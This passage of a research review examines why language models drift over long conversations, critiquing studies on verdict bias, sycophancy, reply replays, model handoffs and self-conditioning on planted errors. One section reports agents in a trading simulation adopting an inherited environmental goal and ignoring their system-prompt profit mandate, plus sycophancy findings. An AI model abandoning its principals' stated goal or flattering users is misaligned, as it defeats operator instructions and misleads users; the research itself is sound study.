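This leftover effect may not come from length alone, because the analysis counts only one kind of behaviour at a time, and only in the chatbot's replies. A hundred more messages also contain the user's statements, from which a chatbot could learn to return affection even if it had never expressed any. The researchers chose how much history to include but did not control the dose, which depended on the transcript.

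### Skewed verdicts at four lengths

Temkit did control the content, by giving models histories of earlier judgements. The updated version of *AMEL* covers 12 models and 84,088 calls. Each history has 5, 10, 20 or 50 turns and contains mostly "yes" verdicts, mostly "no" verdicts or equal numbers of both. The models judged each of 63 test items ten times per condition.

The bias score is the change in the probability of a target verdict compared with a clean conversation. The target is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two. The overall effect size was *d* = −0.17, meaning the average score was 0.17 standard deviations below zero. The history changed the model's most common answer in 15.3 percent of the combinations of model, item and history.

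Temkit describes the negative average as a shift towards "no", including after balanced histories. The formula implies the opposite. After a mostly-"no" or balanced history, a negative score means that the model said "no" less often. The scores by type of history, from the first version of the study with 11 models, then look like this:

| History | Average score | Change in the probability of "yes" |
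|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.107 | +10.7 points |
| Balanced | −0.097 | +9.7 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.049 | +4.9 points |

Two other results in the study agree with the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" inappropriate in all ten clean runs. After a mostly-"no" history, it approved the comment all ten times, which the study scores as −1. In code review, the same model's token probability for "yes" started at 13 percent and rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories.

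If the formula is right, every type of history made models more lenient, and mostly-"no" histories did so the most. Models therefore did not follow the majority verdict, and *AMEL* provides much less support for the learning explanation than it seemed to. A contrast effect might explain the leniency, since a rude comment looks mild after threats and hate speech. If the study's prose is right instead, the skewed histories did pull verdicts towards their own majority. Imitation of a negative history is also hard to detect when a model starts out saying "yes" only 13 percent of the time, because that figure has little room to fall.

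The finding about length does not depend on the direction. In the first version, the fitted trend was only about 0.2 points between 5 and 50 turns, and neither the mostly-"yes" nor the mostly-"no" histories showed a clear trend on their own. Dose grew with length, from four or five majority verdicts to about 45, so neither seems to matter much after the first five turns, unless their effects cancelled out.

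### The filler and position controls

Balanced histories still consist of judgements, so Temkit also tested 50 factual questions and answers as the history, including one about the capital of France. This control covered two small models and 21 code-review items. The table shows the drop in the probability of "no", calculated with the formula.

| Model | After 50 balanced judgements | After 50 factual answers |
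|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 30 points | 5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45 points | 18 points |

Both histories had the same number of turns, so most of the effect must come from something other than turn count. Llama's 18 points could come from length or from something the factual answers have in common, such as being short and confident. However, the control does not match the histories' token counts. Code with a verdict is usually much longer than a question about a capital city, so token length could explain some of the difference between the two histories.

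In another control, Temkit used a 50-turn history with five biased turns and 45 balanced ones, placing the biased turns at the start, at the end, or spread throughout. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, close to the −0.39 for a history in which every turn was biased. Temkit concludes that five biased turns are enough, wherever they appear.

But a completely balanced history of 50 turns had almost the same effect, with the two models scoring −0.30 and −0.45, an average of about −0.38. The five biased turns may therefore have added nothing, which would explain why moving them made no difference. To test whether their position matters, an experimenter would need a task on which biased and balanced histories have clearly different effects.

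The study has other weaknesses. Its only author wrote all the test items and sorted them into clear and ambiguous cases. Five outside annotators sorted the items again, and their agreement was only 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For code review, the only task used in the filler and position controls, agreement was 0.28.

About 7 percent of answers did not contain a clear "yes" or "no". These were more common in clean conversations (9.7 percent) than after mostly-"no" histories (6.3 percent), so dropping them could bias the comparison. They were concentrated in two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often replied that the verdict depended on the circumstances. Temkit calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about the missing answers, the overall effect could be anywhere from −0.025 to −0.32, so it remains negative but its size is uncertain.

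### Does early saturation fit learning?

Temkit argues that a plateau after five turns does not fit gradual Bayesian updating, and compares it to the equilibria that Dongre and colleagues describe. But Bayesian updating is gradual only if each turn carries weak evidence. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 against a lenient standard, and each turn is four times as likely under that standard as under the alternative. The probability of the lenient standard rises from 10 percent to 31 percent after one turn, 64 percent after two and 99 percent after five. Nearly all the change would happen within the shortest history *AMEL* tested.

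The small effect is also consistent with in-context learning, since the law Arora and colleagues derived allows for small shifts that level off.

If the models were learning in context, it is harder to say what they learned. Mostly-"no" and balanced histories had similar effects, so the models may have learned from something the two kinds of history share. For example, a model that rejects nearly all code when it sees one piece alone may adjust its standard after seeing a few other pieces. That would still be in-context learning, but of a different kind from copying the majority verdict.

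Degradation fits the plateau less well, because fifty turns contain roughly ten times as much text as five and should weaken the original instruction further. Interference fits an early plateau, but it is hard to see why competition from histories of mostly "no" answers would make GPT-4.1 Nano, which usually rejects code, approve more of it.

The plateau may not hold for every model. GPT-4.1 Nano's token probabilities were similar after 5 and 50 turns, but Llama 3.2 3B's did not level off as clearly. Histories of one to four judgements would test learning better than longer ones, especially if the experimenter also included a history with no "yes" verdicts.

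A further test in *AMEL* shows that the order of items can produce a trend that looks like drift. Three models judged all 21 items in one conversation, with the clearly acceptable items first and the clearly unacceptable ones last. The rate of "no" answers rose from 7 percent near the start to 100 percent by the fourteenth item. Because the later items deserved a "no", this rise does not show whether the models' earlier answers had any effect. When Temkit mixed acceptable and unacceptable items, there was no significant trend.

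### Four kinds of talk before the same question

Neergaard and colleagues asked models 999 factual questions, either alone or as the last turn of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. They also varied the content of the earlier turns, which consisted of procedural confirmations, discussion of the question's subject, vague discussion of invented terms, or the same vague discussion with added pressure towards the wrong answer. The models could reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

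The table shows the trend in accuracy as conversations get longer. A positive value means that the odds of a correct answer rose.

| Preceding talk | Phi-4-mini | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | +0.043 | +0.115 | +0.085 |
| On the same subject | +0.011 | +0.028 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| Vague | +0.022 | +0.023 | −0.002 (not significant) |
| Misleading | +0.013 | +0.008 (not significant) | −0.015 |

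Content and length interact if the trend in accuracy with length differs between types of content. In Qwen2.5, the trend was 0.100 lower with misleading talk than with procedural talk. The other two models' accuracy did not fall as conversations got longer, but it improved less when the talk was misleading.

The misleading content explains only part of the gap. Phi-4-mini's trend was about the same with misleading talk as with harmless discussion of the subject, so for that model procedural talk stands out. The confirmations may have taught the models to give short, direct answers. DeepSeek-7B had the most room to improve from such practice. With no preceding talk, it was right 14 percent of the time, wrong 44 percent of the time, and otherwise said it did not know. Guessing "yes" or "no" would produce about as many right answers as wrong ones, so many of its errors probably came from how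 it handled the question format.

As misleading talk continued, Qwen2.5 made more errors and also answered "I don't know" less often. Neergaard and colleagues regard this combination as the main safety concern. But the model also answered "I don't know" less often as harmless and vague talk grew longer, so only the fall in accuracy was specific to misleading talk.

Here too, dose increases with length, because the longer misleading conversations contain more misleading turns. Qwen2.5's decline could come from the extra misleading turns, the extra length or both. A 21-turn conversation with five misleading turns and 15 procedural ones would help separate these effects, though the procedural turns might themselves improve accuracy.

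The kind of context also matters for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people, about 34,000 tokens each on average. They then asked five models for personal advice with no context, with synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, with the user's real conversations, or with a memory profile of key facts about the user drawn from those conversations.

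For Llama 4 Scout, unrelated conversations raised agreement by 15 percent, and the user's own conversations raised it by 25 percent. More than half of the increase therefore appeared without any information about the user. That part could come from length or from the ordinary helpful replies in the synthetic conversations. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, unrelated conversations raised agreement by 9 percent, but memory profiles raised it by 45 percent. A profile is a summary, so text shorter than the original conversation can have a large effect if it is dense with relevant information.

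Jain and colleagues also tested whether models' explanations of politics reflected the user's own views. Participants rated explanations from two models, and the explanations reflected their views more only when the model could infer those views accurately from the conversation. This would be expected from in-context learning, because a model needs evidence of a user's politics to move towards them, and a long context alone doesn't provide it.

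### A control with the same number of turns

When a user keeps changing a task's requirements, a longer conversation usually contains more changes. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a test of such conversations from problems in coding, maths, databases and other areas. The user may ask for one programming language and later switch to another, or add a constraint and later withdraw it. By the end, the requirements still in force are the same as those in the original problem.

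When Zhang and colleagues replaced and withdrew more requirements, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384. But the conversations also grew from 13 to 37 turns on average, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the changes from the effect of length. They therefore added a control that gives all the final requirements in the first message, after which the user only confirms that nothing has changed. The control has the same number of turns as the conversation with changes and nearly as much user text, about 13,200 characters compared with 14,600.

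| Task | Number of tasks | Single message | Control | Changing requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| School maths | 21 | 0.952 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Database queries | 21 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.571 |
| Describing tables in words | 24 | 0.499 | 0.497 | 0.219 |
| Summaries | 18 | 0.294 | 0.321 | 0.188 |
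| Calling software functions | 21 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| All tasks | 125 | 0.778 | 0.734 | 0.469 |

The extra turns lowered the overall score by 0.044, and the changing requirements lowered it by another 0.265. The extra turns alone therefore account for about a seventh of the total loss.

The maths problems account for all of that seventh. The model solved 20 of 21 maths problems from a single message but only 14 in either kind of long conversation. Without the maths problems, the control would score 0.748, slightly more than the 0.743 for single messages, so the extra turns did no measurable harm to the other tasks as a whole.

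It is less clear why maths was different. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss in the control to premature commitment, where the model settles on an answer too early. It can attempt the problem after the first message, and its later answers may then build on an early mistake. The two conditions had equal scores, but the model may have failed on different problems or for different reasons when the requirements changed. There were also only 21 problems, so one more correct answer in either condition would have raised that condition's score by almost 5 points.

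The control rules out turn count as the main cause on most of these tasks, but it does not isolate the effect of changing requirements, because it gives them all at the start while the other condition reveals them over many turns. Laban and colleagues found that revealing a task gradually lowers scores even when no requirements change. A second control could reveal the final requirements one at a time, without changing any, over the same number of turns.

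The loss from changing requirements may not be in-context learning either. Old requirements could interfere with new ones, or the model could fail to identify which ones still apply. Zhang and colleagues found that models often correctly left out requirements that the user had deleted. When the user replaced a value in a function call, a common error was to put the new value in the wrong place. Such errors look more like trouble tracking changes than imitation of old text. The comparison comes from one model, Qwen3.5-122B, so other models may respond differently to the extra turns.

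### A fuller design

None of these experiments varies turns and tokens separately. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, describes turn count as a weak measure of how much history a model has to process, because a turn can be any length. Returning to the formality example, researchers could test seven kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | Exchanges | Tokens | User's messages |
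|---|---|---|---|
| Short neutral | 10 | 2,000 | 10 neutral |
| Wordy neutral | 10 | 8,000 | 10 neutral, each much longer |
| Long neutral | 40 | 8,000 | 40 neutral |
| Short casual | 10 | 2,000 | 10 casual |
| Mixed casual | 40 | 8,000 | 10 casual, 30 neutral |
| Mixed formal | 40 | 8,000 | 10 formal, 30 neutral |
| Long casual | 40 | 8,000 | 40 casual |

Each comparison changes one thing, as far as possible:

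| Comparison | What changes | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy neutral and short neutral | Tokens | Degradation, or too little training on long texts |
| Long neutral and wordy neutral | Turns | Too little training on conversations with many turns |
| Mixed casual and long neutral | Content | Learning or interference |
| Mixed formal and long neutral | Reversed content | Learning, if formal messages reduce drift and casual ones increase it |
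| Long casual and mixed casual | Dose | Casual messages after the first 10 still have an effect |
| Effect of 10 casual messages in long and in short conversations | Length at a fixed dose | Length makes the model more or less susceptible to the same messages |

The last comparison measures how conversation length changes the effect of casual messages without also increasing their number. A smaller effect in the long conversations would be ambiguous, because the model might respond to the share of casual messages or treat the neutral ones as weak evidence of formality. The position of the casual messages also needs to vary. If they always come last, they may have a large effect only because they are recent.

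With the invented figures, formal messages could reduce drift by at most 8 points, so the comparison with reversed content would reveal little. A milder system prompt that produced informal replies about half the time would suit this comparison better, but the assistant would be less like one a developer would use.

Each conversation needs to be run more than once, because a model can answer the same question differently by chance. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a useful control in which the model gets the same question five times, each time in a fresh conversation. Changes over a long conversation count as drift only if they exceed the variation between these repetitions.

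Smaller effects take more runs to detect. With the invented figures, an experiment would need about 130 independent conversations of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 17-point interaction at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the true interaction were 6 points, it would need more than 900 of each kind. With 21 items, *AMEL*'s filler and position controls could detect only large differences.

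Because token counts differ between models, Li and colleagues matched the number of words when they compared several.

The experimenter also has to decide who writes the assistant's earlier replies. Fixed replies keep the conversations comparable, but they also serve as examples for the model. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, the earlier replies had been checked for errors, so longer conversations gave models more good examples to imitate. A fixed history of formal replies could hide drift in the same way. If the model writes its own replies, casual messages may lead to casual replies, which add to the casual text in the conversation in a way the experimenter does not control. Running the experiment both ways would show how much of the drift comes from the user's messages alone and how much builds up through the model's own replies.

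## Experiments that edit or replace the conversation history

Researchers also separate the causes of drift by keeping the user's messages, editing or replacing the model's earlier replies, and letting the model answer again. These experiments show that earlier replies can improve or worsen later ones, and that models pick up style, working habits and sometimes goals from replies that another model wrote.

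### How a replay works

Suppose an assistant told to write formal English makes a joke at turn 20, the user answers "lol", and the assistant is chatty by turn 40. In a replay, the researcher replaces the joke with a formal sentence, keeps every user message, and has the model regenerate its final reply. A more thorough version regenerates every assistant reply after the edit.

Keeping the user's messages fixed removes a large source of chance variation. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, ran each scenario twice with a simulated user. The two conversations rarely matched, and the assistant behaved differently in 28 to 37 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Without fixed messages, a researcher could easily mistake such differences for the effect of an edit.

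A replay keeps the user's original messages, although a real user would have reacted to the edited reply. In the example, the user still writes "lol" after a formal sentence, and any casualness that the joke encouraged in the user stays in the conversation. A replay therefore measures the direct effect of the assistant's replies but not the effect they have by changing what the user writes.

A model may also answer differently the second time by chance, so the best comparison is with a replay that uses the original history.

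### Replacing every earlier reply

Li and colleagues replayed conversations in which the user reveals a task piece by piece. They used five models and six kinds of task, including maths problems, database queries and calls to software functions. They replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again, a method they call neutralization.

Across 2,973 conversations, removing the earlier replies (neutralization) raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577. Splitting the tasks had lowered the five models' scores by about 0.19 on average, so neutralization recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

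The small average change combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls and fell by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because models can build on an earlier draft of a program. Four models improved overall, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. On tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, neutralization turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

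Neutralization, which replaces each reply with "Acknowledged", also shortens the conversation, so Li and colleagues added a length-matched control that repeats the word to fill the original length. In 264 conversations chosen before they saw the results, neutralization raised scores by 0.069 and the control raised them by 0.068. The gain therefore came mainly from removing the replies' content, and hardly at all from shortening the context.

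This is good evidence against a length effect in these conversations, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to +0.035, so length could still account for up to about half of the gain. Matching the number of words also left substantial differences in token counts. No reply could exceed 1,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about conversations that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

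The result also does not show that the models had learned from their earlier replies. A wrong draft could do harm because the model imitates it or because its text competes with the user's requirements, and neutralization removes both kinds of harm.

### Replacing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues then looked for the replies that affected the final score. They selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when it got the whole task at once. They made copies of each conversation, replaced one reply in each copy with "Acknowledged", and had the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7 percent of the conversations, at least one such edit improved the final score.

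That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each conversation had about six chances to improve, one for each reply that could be edited. If rerunning a failed conversation unedited improved the score 15 percent of the time, six independent reruns would produce at least one improvement in 62 percent of conversations.

The unedited replay is therefore essential, and Li and colleagues ran it on 40 of the conversations, all from Qwen3-14B. Editing a reply raised the score by 0.085 more than rerunning the conversation unchanged. The effect is real for this model, but 127 of the 219 edits made no difference. Another 57 did better than the unedited rerun, and 35 did worse.

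The effect of an edit was almost unrelated to how far the edited reply was from the final message. This counts against a simple account in which the most recent replies have the most influence. It fits the Bayesian model of learning, where order makes no difference, but it would also fit the language model repeating an early mistake in later replies.

### Errors that carry over in real conversations

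Split tasks are artificial, since real users change the subject. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges. Four models answered each user message after the first, with either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

| What the model sees | Models whose answer quality was comparable to that with the full history |
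|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 |
| Only the current message | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a generous standard here because it includes cases where the full history was clearly better but the confidence intervals were no more than 10 percentage points apart. Dropping all the replies lowered quality somewhat. The loss was smaller when the replies in the history were the model's own than in the main test, which used replies from the original chat logs. The losses were small partly because 36.4 percent of the later user messages were self-contained and needed no history.

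A model's earlier replies can also make its later ones worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting that suited only UMAP, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier reply, it wrote correct code. A judge model found problems of this kind in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies, or 14.3 percent. In the most common problem, the model continued with the content or style of an earlier answer after the user had asked for something else.

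To test whether length was responsible, Huang and colleagues replaced all the assistant text before 96 of these replies with filler of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or unrelated code. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the judge found no carry-over in any of the 96 cases.

The test shows that unrelated text of the same length does not produce these particular errors, but the result is less decisive than it looks. When an error repeated a false fact from an earlier reply, removing that fact from the history made it almost certain that the error would disappear. The test also didn't include a replay with the original history, and some of the 96 problems might have disappeared in such a replay just because GPT-5.2 was answering a second time.

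The filler also had a side effect. In one conversation, GPT-5.2 treated the Wikipedia passages as its own words, remarking that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and apologizing for them.

### Conversations that need a running total

In Şenol's comparison on split maths problems, keeping the model's own replies in the conversation history lowered the share of problems solved by 21 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 29 for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout's drop of 10 points was not statistically significant.

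He then built dialogues of 100 turns (a user message and its reply) in which the model has to track something, such as the stock in several warehouses. Each user message reports new events and asks a question, and a program computes the right answer. Şenol graded the questions by difficulty and included some dialogues in which every question was easy.

With the full history, all three models started at an accuracy of about 0.6 and fell to roughly 0.1 within twenty turns. In the dialogues that stayed easy, their accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 0.10 and 0.14. It was between 0.82 and 0.86 when the models saw a correct summary of the current state and the latest message instead of the full history.

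Even when the questions are matched for difficulty, answering them from the full history takes more work than answering from the summary. At turn 80, a model with the full history has to combine 80 turns of deliveries and transfers, or rely on a total from one of its earlier answers, which may be wrong. A model with the summary needs to update the total only once. This difference could account for the full drop in accuracy even if a long context did no harm in itself.

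Şenol warns that this comparison, like the one on maths problems, does not isolate the effect of the replies' content, because the summary shortened the context, removed the replies and supplied the right state at once. He says the comparison tests a remedy, not a mechanism. He did not run a version with only the user's messages, which would have helped to separate these effects.

Şenol asked GPT-4o-mini for several answers to the same prompt. In the last 20 turns, its answers still agreed with each other 64 percent of the time, although only 8 percent were right. The model often gave the same wrong answer, which hints that it kept working from the same mistaken total.

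### Continuing another model's conversation

Researchers can also replace the earlier replies with another model's instead of deleting them. If in-context learning causes the drift, the model being tested should become more like the model whose replies it reads.

Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, tested this with writing style. One model answered the first four messages of a conversation and another model answered the rest. The user's messages were scripted, so they were the same for every model. Tian trained a classifier to recognize models by their writing and used it to measure how much the second model's replies resembled the first's. The handover raised the classifier's log-odds for the first model by 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by almost 700.

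Tian then rewrote the earlier replies while trying to keep their meaning. Paraphrasing them removed much of the shift, and rewriting them in the style of a third model moved the new replies towards that model. This resembles the reversed-content test, because similar content in a different style moved the replies in a different direction. Interference does not obviously explain that result. The new replies also repeated little of the history's wording. For DeepSeek, only 1.3 percent of eight-word sequences also appeared in the history. Some of the shift remained when the user moved on to an unrelated task.

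This is some of the clearest evidence that models learn from earlier replies, but it concerns style. Agents can also pick up ways of working. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (*New Model, Old Habits*, 2026) switched models partway through series of related tasks such as shopping and travel planning. On shopping tasks, when Qwen3.5-27B inherited the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it mentioned the budget and checked its work less often, almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model did both more often after inheriting the larger one's history.

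A weak model's history also contains more failures, which could make later tasks harder. Choi and colleagues therefore compared only runs with the same pattern of earlier successes and failures. Inheriting a stronger model's history still generally helped, and inheriting a weaker model's history still generally hurt, but the effects were smaller. The purchases and plans behind those successes could still differ, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of habits.

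Experiments can separate the conversation from the work more cleanly with coding agents, because these agents store their work in files outside the conversation. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheaper and a more capable model during a task. The new model received the edited files with or without the earlier conversation.

| Switch | Tasks solved with the history | Tasks solved without the history |
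|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT, weaker to stronger | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude, stronger to weaker | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT, stronger to weaker | 81.0% | 75.4% |

Dropping the history shortens the context in every row, but it helped when a weaker model had written the history and hurt when a stronger one had. Length alone cannot explain both results, so some of the difference must come from what the history contains, though that includes useful facts about the task as well as habits the model can imitate.

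Even a short history can affect a model's next reply. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model start a conversation and another write only the last reply. In three-turn conversations with accumulating constraints, the switch changed the share of fully compliant answers by between −8 and +13 percentage points, depending on the pair. The largest gain came when GPT-5-nano continued from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another test, the models answered questions about a passage that stayed in the context. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models sometimes stayed consistent with the first model's answers instead of rechecking the passage.

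The quality of a borrowed history can change which model ranks higher. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) rewrote the character's lines in five role-playing conversations without changing the events. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro when the lines were vivid and specific, and below it when they were generic and repetitive.

Replies written by another model may not affect a model exactly as its own would. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models predict the next token more confidently when reading their own text than when reading another model's. The difference was almost absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Large models therefore process edited or substituted replies somewhat differently from their own, so experiments that use such replies could overestimate or underestimate the influence of a model's own words.

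### Goals inherited from a weaker agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* applies the same idea to the stock-trading simulation. The researchers gave agents the goal of maximizing profit while emails and news urged them to protect the environment. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but seven newer models, all from 2025, showed almost no drift. The newer models then spent ten steps continuing a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted.

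In a variant with a temporary goal, the system prompt instructed the agent to minimize emissions until they fell below a threshold and then pursue profit. GPT-4o-mini completed the 16 or 32 steps of the emissions phase and the first ten steps of the profit phase before a newer model took over.

Another test, goal reversal, used each model's own history. The agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt at the top of the context to make low emissions the goal, without adding a message to announce the change.

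| Model | Takes over a run that has drifted | Recovers fully after a temporary goal | Adopts the reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to profit | After 16 and 32 steps | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Returns to profit | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Identifies the goal but recovers only partly | After 16 steps only | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Not consistently | Yes |
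| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Identifies the goal but recovers only partly | Not consistently | Usually |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Not consistently | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Not consistently | No |

A model that resists pressure from the start will not necessarily correct a run that has already gone wrong. The earlier replies may be only part of the reason. When an agent drifts, the simulation sends it praise to reinforce the change. A model that takes over a drifted run therefore reads messages that it would never have received in its own run, which approve of the environmental strategy. It might reasonably infer that the fund now wants this strategy. The drifted history also came from a single GPT-4o-mini run, so another run might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

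Most models drifted more after the 32-step phase than after the 16-step one, and the researchers suggest that context length may play a part. But the longer phase also contains about twice as many decisions that favour low emissions and leaves the new model with more low-emission stocks to sell, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The shorter test also used fewer runs.

Goal reversal is hard to explain only by a loss of attention to the system prompt. If the new instruction had just become weak, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 should have fallen back on some default. Instead they continued to pursue profit, as in their histories, although the emails in this phase also contained arguments for profit, which may have contributed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reason before acting, it usually noticed the conflict, writing in one run, "I've been doing the complete opposite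 of my mandate!"

### Learning, consistency or an unclear instruction

An agent might keep an inherited goal because it learned the goal from the conversation history, because it avoids reversing decisions that appear to be its own, or because its instructions are ambiguous. The second explanation is also in-context learning in the broad sense, since the agent is responding to evidence in the prompt, but its effect should be narrower. An agent that only avoids reversing its decisions should keep the wrong stocks but buy the right ones with new money, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal should also use new money to buy stocks that serve that goal.

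After taking over the drifted run, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally took actions that increased the drift, which suggests that they had adopted the goal. After the 32-step temporary phase, most models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the old ones, which looks more like consistency or uncertainty about what they were supposed to do.

The instructions left some doubt on this point. In the version that ends with low emissions, the system prompt contains an explicit order to sell high-emission stocks. In the version that ends with profit, the order is only implied, because the budget that must go into suitable stocks includes earlier investments "that can be sold if no longer optimal". In one run, Qwen3-235B identified two stocks as prime candidates for sale but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

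To test whether an unclear prompt explained the drift, the researchers compared runs that began with drift, with and without the requirement to reallocate existing investments. The clearer prompt made GPT-5-mini follow the profit goal consistently. For most other models it reduced drift only slightly or not at all, so ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation.

A general tendency to prioritize other messages over the system prompt does not explain the results either. In a separate test, a user message directly contradicted the goal in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it readily adopted inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always followed the user message but accepted the reversed goal when the system prompt changed.

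Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Only Qwen3-235B drifted noticeably after taking over a run that had come under pressure. The researchers think the simpler task made the right action clearer. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue as doctors see them, so the effects of bad decisions on the queue disappear without anyone reversing them. Unwanted stocks, by contrast, stay in the portfolio until the agent sells them.

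An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the new agent an empty portfolio, so that it has nothing to sell, and presenting the old trades either as the agent's own or as a report on a predecessor's work. If the agent bought the wrong stocks in both cases, it would probably have learned the goal from the examples. If it did so only when the trades appeared to be its own, consistency with its past behavior would be the better explanation.

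## Comparisons across model size and capability

Stronger models usually learn faster from their context and handle long inputs better. They should therefore drift more than weaker models if drift comes from in-context learning, and less if it comes from context-length degradation.

### Why stronger models might drift more or less

Larger models (those with more parameters) seem to learn more from context. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that only large models, such as the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, learned from examples alone which label goes with which input. Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models tend to pick up demonstrated behaviour from fewer examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that the larger models in the Qwen3-VL family, which read both images and text, gained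 more from demonstrations and kept improving as the number of demonstrations rose from 16 to 32.

In the Bayesian model, each turn shifts a faster learner's odds more. Suppose each casual turn has a likelihood ratio of 2 for a stronger model and 1.5 for a weaker one. If both start at 99 to 1 against a chatty reply, the stronger model reaches even odds after about 7 casual turns and the weaker one after about 11.

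The prediction weakens if the stronger model also has a firmer prior. With prior odds of 9,999 to 1, it would need about 13 casual turns to reach even odds, so it would drift later than the weaker model despite learning faster. With prior odds of about 2,600 to 1, both models would reach even odds after the same number of turns.

Better instruction following could give a model a stronger prior about how to reply. It could also make the model update less on each turn. For example, if a model has learned that the developer sets the tone, the user's slang is only weak evidence about which tone to use.

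Larger models may not have firmer priors against unwanted behaviour. Arora and colleagues trained small models of several sizes on artificial data, then fine-tuned them towards one of five patterns. The larger models' priors changed more slowly, so the same amount of safety training might leave a larger model with a weaker prior against unwanted behaviour than a smaller one.

The degradation explanation predicts that stronger models will drift less. The mismatch explanation predicts the same if developers train their stronger models on longer conversations, as they may. Less drift in stronger models would be evidence against simple learning, but it would not distinguish degradation from mismatch.

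### Errors planted in a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the effects of length and content in the same task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. Each user message names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the result. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −31, the right reply is 26.

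Among Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models went longer without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

These runs don't show why larger models lasted longer. A model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer in its history to imitate. If mistakes were independent, a model that was right on 99 percent of turns would have an even chance of making at least one mistake within 69 turns, while a model that was right on 99.9 percent would reach the same odds at 693 turns. A larger model could therefore do better over a long conversation even if an error in its history influenced it as much as it would a smaller model.

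To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100:

| History | Effect on accuracy at turn 100 | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | Lower than at the start | Improves with size, and is nearly perfect in three models with over 200 billion parameters |
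| Some answers wrong | Falls further as the share of errors rises | The harm remains even in the largest models |
| Some or all answers wrong, Qwen3 with reasoning | Stays about the same | No clear harm at the sizes tested |

The researchers call the harm from planted errors self-conditioning. Larger models overcame most of the decline that occurred even when the history was correct, but not self-conditioning. This is the most direct evidence that the two effects change differently with model size, and it supports the view that in-context learning contributes to drift.

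Whether self-conditioning grows with model size is less clear. One figure caption in the paper says it does, but the main text says only that larger models do not reduce it. The answer can also depend on the measure. A fall from 99 to 90 percent accuracy is smaller in percentage points than a fall from 60 to 40, but about three times as large in log-odds.

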